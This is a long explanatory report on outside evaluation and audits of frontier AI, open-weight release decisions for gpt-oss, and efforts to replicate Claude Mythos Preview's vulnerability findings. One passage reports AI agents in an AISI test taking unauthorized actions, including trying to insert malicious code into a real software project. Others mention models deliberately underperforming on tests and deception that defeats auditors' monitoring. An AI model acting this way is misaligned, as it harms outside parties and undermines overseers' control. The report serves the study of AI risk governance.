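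The most detailed treatment of these risks comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from the AI companies. The report rates how much each kind of access adds to each of several risks. Three kinds of access and three of the risks give an idea of the pattern:

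| What an evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting around its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High |

Every kind of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only send prompts could collect answers for distillation, which is why the first row has a medium rating for theft. The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous overall. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a test ends add to the danger at every level. Most of the remedies are standard computer security: accounts that expire automatically, recorded sessions, and access limited to what the test requires. Hurel and colleagues conclude that developers and evaluators need shared rules, and argue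 against a blanket restriction.

The ratings are expert judgements, and the report describes them as indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real examples did not involve outside evaluators. The closest case is Meta's LLaMA. Meta sent the model's weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Evaluators can instead do white-box tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, although a determined attacker might still reconstruct parts of the model. Google supported the RUSI project, and AI companies have an interest in how large these risks appear, but the report favours more outside testing, under better controls.

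Some software could protect both the company's model and the evaluator's test. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial by Anthropic and AISI of software from the nonprofit OpenMined that runs a test inside a sealed computing environment. The evaluator does not see the model's weights, and the company does not see the questions, which would also help keep benchmarks secret. So far the partners have tried it only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

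Outside testing went wrong in July 2026, though not through theft. AISI was testing how well AI agents, models that can take actions on a computer, could break into a simulated network. It had given them internet access and switched off safety filters. AISI found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the 122 runs, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a real public software project. It knew of no resulting harm outside the test. Irregular reported a similar accident around the same time. OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its rules for outside tests that involve internet access or reduced safeguards.

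These accidents show that deeper access is not always more dangerous. Turning off the filters counts as black-box access, the lowest of the three levels, while an evaluator who only reads activations gives the model no new way to reach the internet. The accidents are a good reason to isolate tests properly, but a much weaker reason to keep evaluators from looking inside a model.

### Researchers without an invitation

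Most people who study closed models have no agreement with the developer and use the same service as everyone else. Its terms usually forbid harmful requests, which a safety researcher may have to make. For example, a researcher testing whether a chatbot will help a scammer write to elderly victims has to ask it for such a message. The request looks the same to the company as one from a scammer, so the company may close the account. The researcher loses the experiment, and perhaps a tool needed for other work. Brundage and colleagues warn that fear of suspension or legal action can discourage people from doing such research or publishing the results.

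The company can reasonably object to exempting researchers, since every scammer would claim to be one. A safe harbour is meant to solve this by protecting only people who meet certain conditions. It is a promise, in law or in the company's policy, not to punish people who test in good faith and follow published rules. In the version that Brundage and colleagues propose, researchers must report what they find responsibly, must not copy or misuse sensitive information, and must not break other laws. Anyone who claims the protection has to show that they met the conditions, which a scammer who used the model's answers to defraud people could not do. Disputes can be decided afterwards.

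The protection would have to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because otherwise a company could end an unwelcome study by closing the researcher's account. Automatic filters would probably still block some legitimate tests, because they act before anyone has examined the researcher's claim, but the company could restore the account later.

Even without a law, developers could publish permission to test, provide a place to report problems and promise not to retaliate, as many software companies already do for people who find security flaws. Hurel and colleagues include safe-harbour terms for good-faith research in their list of contractual controls, so the idea has support among people whose main concern is security. These terms would make uninvited researchers safer, but they would still be testing the product that customers use, without access to a helpful-only model or the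 activations.

Invited auditors may need legal protection too. A company whose share price falls after a bad report might sue the auditor, which usually has far less money. Brundage and colleagues favour some protection but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm within the scope of the audit.

### Audits instead of invitations

Brundage and colleagues want to replace these negotiated arrangements with something closer to financial auditing. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims against non-public evidence, and would examine the whole company instead of one model. A developer might have a well-protected public chatbot and also a more capable model, with fewer safeguards, that only its staff use. Even an accurate test of the chatbot could miss the main danger. Its results could also be out of date within days if the company relaxed a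 filter or connected the chatbot to a new tool.

The proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust:

| Level of assurance | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
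| Moderate | Months | Grey-box access, safety documents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | All relevant systems and records, with inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

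Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance for all developers near the frontier, and moderate assurance soon for the most advanced developers. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at the limited level. The two highest levels are not yet practical. Estimates of audit costs are loose, but they suggest that money is not the main obstacle for a large developer. Even IBM's small Granite model cost roughly ten times the starting price of a moderate audit, and the largest developers spend far more.

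Auditors' independence is harder to arrange. Under the proposal, lead auditors could not own shares in the company, and audit firms would avoid depending heavily on one client. Payment could not depend on the findings, a condition that OpenAI says it already meets. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again may still want to please the client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop major frauds, as warnings about depending on a few large customers. They want other ways of paying auditors, as well as accreditation and a body to oversee their work.

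The proposal would also reverse the arrangement in METR's contract. The company could correct factual errors and record its objections, but the auditor would decide the conclusions. The public would get a summary the auditor had confirmed as fair. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors do.

Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR or Apollo Research, and its lead author is at AVERI, an institute devoted to AI auditing. Their field would gain work and influence if audits became standard, much as lawyers gained from the rules they defended against accountants. That is a reason to examine the details, particularly any rule about who counts as qualified, but it does not weaken the case for checking a company's claims against evidence the company did not select.

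### What researchers can do with open weights

Nobody needs an invitation to test an open-weight model. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models and of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the note "No company involvement". METR chose which models to test and when, and did not need any company's approval to publish.

A researcher with the weights can fine-tune the model, read its activations, and change them to see the effect, which is most of what a white-box evaluator of a closed model could do. The developer can't set a deadline or close the researcher's account, and other researchers can repeat the experiment on an identical copy. However, unless the developer also publishes its training data and internal test reports, researchers lack the information that an evaluator would receive at the white-box level. They also have to pay for computers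 large enough to run the model.

Results from open-weight models may not apply to closed ones. The closed model may be larger, may have been trained on different data and may have abilities the open one lacks. Its developer may also have put filters around it, so a prompt that defeats an unfiltered open-weight model could fail against the closed service. The filters could also create a false sense of safety by hiding a weakness that both models share.

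If a certain wording gets past the refusals of an open-weight model, anyone with an account can try it on a closed one, as long as the company does not suspend them for it. Findings about a model's internals are harder to check. Suppose researchers discover a pattern of activations that appears whenever an open-weight model deliberately does badly on a test. A closed model has different weights, so the pattern would probably take another form, and the researchers would have to search for it from the beginning. That search requires the closed model's activations, which only the developer can provide.

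## OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, which let outsiders study the inside of a recent OpenAI model without an invitation. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has about 117 billion weights and can run on a single data-centre chip. The smaller one needs 16 gigabytes of memory. The licence lets anyone modify and redistribute both. Researchers later used gpt-oss to try to replicate what Anthropic had reported about its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview.

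OpenAI gave up control of the gpt-oss weights but kept the training data private, and it still offered o3, a stronger model, only as a service. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that people should be able to run and change their own AI, and hoped the world would build on open models made in the United States. The blogger thezvi quotes Altman's statement in full in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* and thinks the company gave in to pressure.

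### Testing a version trained to do harm

Developers of open-weight models had usually tested whether the version they published refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that this is the wrong version to test, because a determined attacker will retrain the model first. Before the release, they retrained gpt-oss themselves, as such an attacker would. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team with more than a million dollars' worth of computing power that could retrain a finished model but not build one from scratch.

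OpenAI made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused. It then trained one copy further on biology tasks, with access to the web, and another on problems from hacking competitions. It published only an outline of the process and did not release the retrained models. Safety is a convincing reason for this secrecy, since those models would have saved a real attacker the work of retraining gpt-oss-120b.

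Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

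Four of its biology tests can be compared with the scores of human experts:

| Test | Experts' score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a strong one | Below both |
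| Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

The released model scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer, so testing only that version would have revealed very little. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and trailed it on the other three tests. On four further tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

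Retraining helped much less with hacking. On professional competition problems the model came within three points of o3, but neither could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided. Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional problem to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, but would risk being noticed when attacking a live system.

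"Worst-case" is a strong term for these results. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their software tools were simple and some scores are uncertain by several points. An attacker with better data might get more capability out of the model. Most of the biology questions are also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and scores on them do not directly measure what a novice could achieve in a laboratory.

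### What the outside reviewers could do

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. The reviewers received private details of the training data and an early draft of the paper, and could question its authors for an hour. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, OpenAI added the test on unpublished procedures because a model may have been trained on the published ones.

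METR (2025) explains that its assignment was narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to the earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR's main unresolved concern was the threshold for calling a model High, and it asked, with good reason, for clear criteria. o3 had passed the expert score on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except the one on published procedures, so a few points on that test might have decided the classification. o3 also fell short on the test that OpenAI added. Another reviewer had recommended dropping the published-procedures test as a poor guide to real laboratory problems, but OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test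 gave the same signal.

OpenAI first replied that it reaches these decisions by weighing test results, likely threats and safeguards together. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It released the weights of gpt-oss but did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it set them. Outsiders can therefore repeat some of the tests but cannot check how close the scores came to High.

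### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, or how much harm a release adds. Estimating this requires choosing a baseline for comparison, and Zhang (2026) warns in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a shared baseline is often difficult to establish.

A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters. Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack in a given year is 1.0 percent without AI. Developers then successively release five open-weight models, each of which raises the chance by 0.2 percentage points, bringing it to 2.0 percent. Suppose also that the chance would be 1.5 percent if attackers had only closed models, whose safeguards they can sometimes bypass.

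| Baseline for the fifth model | Chance at the baseline | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|
| The four earlier open models | 1.8% | 0.2 points |
| Closed models only | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| No AI | 1.0% | 1.0 point |

The fifth developer can truthfully say that holding its model back would lower the risk by only 0.2 points, because the other four are already in circulation. A government deciding whether to allow the whole series should look at the last row. If it permitted any release that raised the risk by less than 0.3 points over the previous one, all five would pass and the risk would double. Wallace and colleagues warn of the same problem with a series of releases, and recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk.

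The baseline for judging gpt-oss changed while OpenAI was testing the model. SecureBio compared the retrained gpt-oss with R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model, and found that gpt-oss generally did better. Then Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to its own comparisons and found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss, so the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss had fallen.

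OpenAI's comparison was cautious in that it retrained only its own model. Retraining the others would probably have raised their scores too and made gpt-oss look like less of an advance. However, the comparison left out the cost of running each model. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, roughly nine times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so fewer people can run it. thezvi raises this difference but is unsure whether it matters for misuse, and Wallace and colleagues concede that they treated test scores as the only factor.

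In thezvi's view, OpenAI was right to combine an absolute limit with a relative one, provided that a bad result would really have stopped the release. The absolute limit stops a long series of small increases in danger. The rule's weakness is that a company can keep matching its rivals as they become more dangerous until it reaches that limit, and OpenAI has not published where it is.

### The developer as its own examiner

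The think-tank researchers Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* for measuring gpt-oss against "a moving target", under an internal policy and without external oversight. OpenAI did have three external reviewers, but they could only advise. OpenAI chose the tests, set the threshold and made the decision.

OpenAI's defenders reply that it published far more than its rivals. thezvi points out that Meta and DeepSeek released models without visibly asking what an attacker could train them to do. Steven Adler, who had criticised OpenAI for quietly dropping a commitment to test for this, praises it for retraining the model and disclosing which advice it rejected. David Manheim thinks OpenAI acted about as responsibly as possible, but calls that "a very low bar".

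Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. DeepSeek did publish a peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model in *Nature* that September. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper for the point that further training can weaken a model's safety protections. Acknowledging this problem does not replace the kind of measurement OpenAI attempted.

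OpenAI's threshold is hard for outsiders to check, but OpenAI published enough for them to disagree with it in detail. Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests, but he saw about a 25 percent chance that people would later judge gpt-oss to have reached the High threshold. He still thought the release made the world safer on balance. thezvi thought it was a huge mistake, mainly because he expected Chinese companies to use gpt-oss for distillation and to work out some of OpenAI's training methods from it. OpenAI's tests did not cover this risk.

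OpenAI also stood to gain from writing the test. *Introducing gpt-oss* presents the externally reviewed method as a step towards "new safety standards for open-weight models". If governments or customers came to expect such a test, OpenAI could afford it more easily than a university laboratory could. Posner's weavers had similar rules, which improved the linen and also kept competitors out, but their rules were backed by the duke's charter, while OpenAI's test is voluntary.

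### Tiered release

Six days before the gpt-oss release, the same three critics had completed a longer proposal, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), which they posted as a preprint in February 2026. Under the proposal, a model's degree of openness would depend on how safe its developer could show it to be. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank admit approved users. Other researchers might work with a model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where they can experiment without receiving the weights. If no arrangement were safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

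Under the proposal, government AI safety institutes, rather than developers, would develop the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues credit some companies with robust safety practices, but argue that separate voluntary assessments cannot ensure safety across the industry. In their example, Anthropic applied extra protections to its closed model Claude Opus 4 because of possible weapons risks, while DeepSeek openly released an R1 update that scored higher on a general index of ability. A general index does not measure help with weapons, as they partly acknowledge, and this weakens the example. It does not affect their broader point that one company can publish what another would consider too dangerous.

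Restricted downloads can leak, as Meta's LLaMA did. A sandbox avoids this, but somebody has to pay for it and supervise it, and its users lose the independence that makes open weights valuable to them. Özcan and colleagues also leave the institutes to set the thresholds, so their proposal does not determine whether gpt-oss belonged in the open tier.

### The 2026 framework applied to gpt-oss

In November 2026, Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It recommends that developers test the most dangerous version that somebody could make from the weights, and cites OpenAI's study as an example. It also argues that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot monitor users or withdraw it. OpenAI had already drawn a similar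 distinction in practice. It treated ChatGPT agent, a closed product, as High in biology and offered it with safeguards, but justified releasing gpt-oss by finding that even the retrained version was below High.

The framework matches the amount of checking to a model's ability compared with the best closed models:

| Compared with the best closed models | What the framework recommends |
|---|---|
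| Above them | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit, continuous monitoring afterwards |
| On a par with them | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below them | Simplified tests and self-governance by the industry and its users |

In August 2025, gpt-oss probably belonged in the middle tier for biology, where the retrained version was close to o3. This placement is uncertain because OpenAI considered ChatGPT agent more dangerous than o3 and released GPT-5 within days of gpt-oss. The framework also does not define, in points or months, how far behind the best closed models counts as "well below". The middle tier calls for standard tests, but the industry had none, so OpenAI had to design its own.

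A model can drop to a lower tier without becoming safer. Since the release of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, gpt-oss has fallen well below the frontier, but it can still do everything it could in 2025, and people have had more than a year to find better ways of using it. Future models could pose a more serious problem. Wallace and colleagues think even small open models may eventually reach High. If closed models had advanced further still by then, anyone relying on the tiers alone would run only simplified tests on a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

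Tse and colleagues have a second classification that should catch such a model. It sorts releases into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards, taking into account who could misuse the model and how well society could cope. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, it restricts access or releases the model in stages, and in the red zone it suspends the release. Tse and colleagues also say developers should periodically review whether a series of releases has added up to too much risk.

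The framework names filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable safeguards, since users cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. OpenAI's experience shows that partial cuts to the data may achieve little. For gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous biology and also cut some general biology datasets roughly in half. Yet the model did about as well on biology as expected from a comparison with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that cut.

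If OpenAI's findings are right, gpt-oss belonged in the green zone. Anyone who shared Greenblatt's estimate of a 25 percent chance that it was High would have had reason to choose yellow. Z.AI followed a yellow-zone procedure with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, a wider group then used it through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights last. OpenAI could likewise have offered gpt-oss through its service for a few weeks and watched for misuse while it could still withdraw the model.

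## Claude Mythos Preview and the attempts to replicate its findings

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, even as a paid service, because of the model's skill at breaking into computers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, says that AI models can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within two days, a security company had shown some of the same flawed code to much cheaper models, including gpt-oss, which OpenAI had put online for anyone to download eight months earlier. The company reported that all of them detected one of the flaws.

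### What Anthropic claimed and what it withheld

Anthropic reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. These were zero-days, flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video-processing program FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. A 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system let an attacker take complete control of some machines over a network.

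Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they had the model search for zero-days because it had nearly reached the top of the usual benchmarks and could not have memorised flaws that nobody had reported. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability, and let it read and run the code. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy reviewed their reports. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

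Anthropic withheld the model and nearly all the evidence. More than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities had no fix yet, so publishing them would have shown attackers where to look. For some vulnerabilities, Carlini and colleagues instead published a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. Any change to the document changes the hash, so once Anthropic publishes the document, readers can confirm that it already existed in April. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. The hash doesn't show that the document is correct or that the flaw matters.

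Keeping unfixed flaws secret is standard practice in computer security, and there is a strong safety reason for it. The secrecy also meant that outsiders could inspect only a handful of examples, all chosen by Anthropic. After Anthropic's first progress report, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, which calls the announcement a fantastic piece of public relations, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complains that Anthropic just asks people to trust it.

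### Who got access

Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. It counted itself among the twelve launch partners, along with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks.

| Date in 2026 | Organisations with access to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| April 7 | 12 named organisations, including Anthropic, and over 40 more that maintain critical software |
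| May 22 | About 50 partners |
| June 2 | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet security requirements |
| October 6 | Existing members begin moving into one tier of a wider programme for verified security professionals |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the June group added suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

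Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Claude Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits are for Anthropic's own product at a price it sets, so they probably cost the company much less than $100 million. Partners who used up their credits would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time.

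Anthropic chose which partners got access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had discussed the model with US officials and suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects, but no outside body reviewed its choices. Several partners sell security products, and they got the model months before smaller competitors. Those competitors then had a commercial reason to argue that the model was unexceptional, while the partners had a reason to praise it.

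Volunteers who maintain open-source software could also apply for access, with mixed success. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In his blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), he recalls accepting an offer of access and signing the contract, after which nothing happened for weeks. Eventually someone who already had the model scanned curl for him and sent a report.

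### Finding a flaw and building an attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit, because the mistake only crashes the program or other defences stop the attacker from getting further. Someone fixing the program has to find the mistake and repair it, while an attacker has to find it and build an exploit.

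Anthropic claimed progress in both finding flaws and building exploits, but its figures for building exploits were more dramatic. Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Carlini and colleagues say nobody trained the model specifically for this, and that its skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. They also report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack and had a working one the next morning.

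In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview. They were most worried that the model could combine the pieces of an attack into a complete one. Showing that a cheap model can recognise a flaw therefore tests only the less important part of Anthropic's case.

### AISLE's test on isolated code

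AISLE, a European start-up, sells an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. Its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, wanted to know how much of Anthropic's published analysis other models could recover. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that AISLE isolated the function containing the FreeBSD flaw and gave it to eight models, most of them open-weight, with some explanation of what the surrounding software does. Each model got one request and no tools. All eight spotted the flaw. The smallest was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion of its weights for each token and costs about 11 cents per million tokens.

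The OpenBSD flaw was much harder because it depends on several conditions that seem incompatible. AISLE's grades for the answers ranged from A+ to F. The larger gpt-oss-120b produced a full explanation of the flaw and a fix close to the real one. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, classified the OpenBSD code as robust. The prompt also included a hint, an instruction to consider the kind of arithmetic that contained the mistake.

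After publication a reader, Chase Brower, gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and ran it properly on April 9, with three runs per model on each version. Six models have complete results:

| Model | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Flagged the flawed FreeBSD code | Flagged the repaired code by mistake |
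|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | A+ | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | A− | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | B− | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | C | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | D | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | F | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| All six | | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The 12 false alarms make the 18 correct detections much less impressive, because a model that calls almost everything dangerous will rarely miss a flaw. Several of the models produced an argument about negative numbers to support their false alarms, but it was wrong because the value in question cannot be negative.

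The consequences are worse when most code is sound, as it usually is. Suppose a company scans 1,000 functions and one has a serious flaw. At these rates the models would flag the flawed function and two thirds of the other 999, so about one alarm in 667 would be real. If each alarm took an hour to check, finding the flaw would take one person about four months of full-time work. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from two in three to about one in 1,000.

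These rates come from tests on one repaired function, which is an unusually difficult case because it looks almost exactly like the flawed one. Models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. Three runs are also too few to establish that gpt-oss-120b is reliable, since a model that wrongly flagged such code half the time would still get all three right one time in eight.

Fort acknowledges most of these limits. He writes that isolating the code gives an upper bound on what the models could do if they had to search on their own, that AISLE did not test tools or working exploits, and that Mythos Preview is almost certainly very capable. When AISLE asked the models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, they gave plausible plans, but none found Mythos Preview's solution to the hardest step, and nobody tested the plans.

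His main argument is that the system around the model matters more than the model. A good system picks out suspicious code, asks a cheap model about all of it, and filters the answers. AISLE sells such a system, so the conclusion suits it. AISLE has also announced that it is joining Cohere, a language model developer that competes with Anthropic. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a former penetration tester, points out that Schneier advises AISLE, whose research he cited when he called Mythos hype. In AISLE's favour, it published its full transcripts and then added a result that damaged its own case.

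### Searching without being told where to look

AISLE's next test removed much of the help. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that goes through every file in a project. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times. AISLE tried six models on the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file. They found the known flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in 1 of 18. The repeated reviews had apparently removed most of the false alarms, but also some real detections. This count leaves out anything else the models flagged in the file.

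AISLE then scanned the entire core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, with a small closed model from OpenAI. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the automatic review. The team examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest and found several real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainer for the affected code soon confirmed one of them. Another was a memory error that had apparently been there for 26 years. When AISLE gave three open-weight models the file containing this error, the models found it in 9 of 10 runs, and the whole effort cost less than $100.

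A cheap system can therefore find new flaws in important software, which is stronger evidence of capability than recognising a flaw in code that someone else has picked out. But when AISLE tested the scanner on 15 vulnerabilities that its commercial product had already found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the scanner reliably caught only a handful. Fort also does not report that the scanner rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

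The researcher who publishes as clearbluejar repeated the FreeBSD search with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 4 31B, on a section of about 50 files. *System Over Model, Tested* reports that both models appeared to miss the flaw at first. In later runs, Gemma found it in all 17 scans of the relevant file, and gpt-oss-20b kept the finding in 11 of 14 repeated reviews. False alarms were a more persistent problem. Gemma's original run reported 30 vulnerabilities, and when clearbluejar checked them all against the source code, only one was a real defect, and it was a different flaw from the one in FreeBSD's security notice.

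An extra step then asked the model whether an attacker could actually reach each suspected flaw. It cut the 30 reports to 5 and kept the FreeBSD flaw when clearbluejar supplied it. This supports Fort's argument about systems, although a person still has to check what is left. (clearbluejar teaches courses on building such systems.)

Two companies tried the more capable public models and got very different results. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, asked models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to find vulnerabilities in the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. None found either, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep named the function. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports much more success with the same two models:

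| Software with the flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan, an encryption library | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Not found in 3 runs |
| FFmpeg | Partial result | Partial result |
| wolfSSL, an encryption library | Partial result | Partial result |

Vidoc's title overstates the results in this table. "Public" means that anyone could pay to use the models, but both are closed, and one belongs to Anthropic. Vidoc also knew which file to scan, did not report the number of false alarms, and did not attempt the FreeBSD exploit. It says that turning such findings into fixes is still difficult, and it sells a product for doing so.

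Vidoc had the model divide each file into sections, then gave each section to a separate agent. Semgrep's request was broader. This difference may explain why the same models did well in one test and badly in the other, and it is a good reason to distrust unqualified claims that a model can or cannot find a given flaw.

Open-weight models have continued to catch up. In August 2026, APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* described a researcher's system that assigns each step of the search for vulnerabilities to a specialised agent and keeps a record of what the agents have tried. The researcher used the system with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Z.AI's open-weight GLM 5.1 to reproduce earlier findings and discover new zero-days.

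### How much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, perhaps as good as an elite security researcher, but that the improvement over earlier models was unclear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the organisations had also started looking much harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if the organisations had had up to $100 million in credits to spend on them.

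A fair comparison would give an old model and a new one the same budget and the same code. The closest example is Mozilla's work on Firefox. Anthropic's progress report of May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, while Opus 4.6 had helped it find fewer than a tenth as many in Firefox 148. The difference is large but hard to interpret without knowing how much computing each search used.

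The same report gives the best evidence that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, carefully checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587, or 90.6 percent, to be real. clearbluejar's unfiltered run with Gemma had 1 real defect in 30. The two systems differed in more than the model, because Mythos Preview could run the software to test possible flaws, while AISLE's scanner only reads code. Epoch AI suggests that skill at building exploits also reduces false alarms, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

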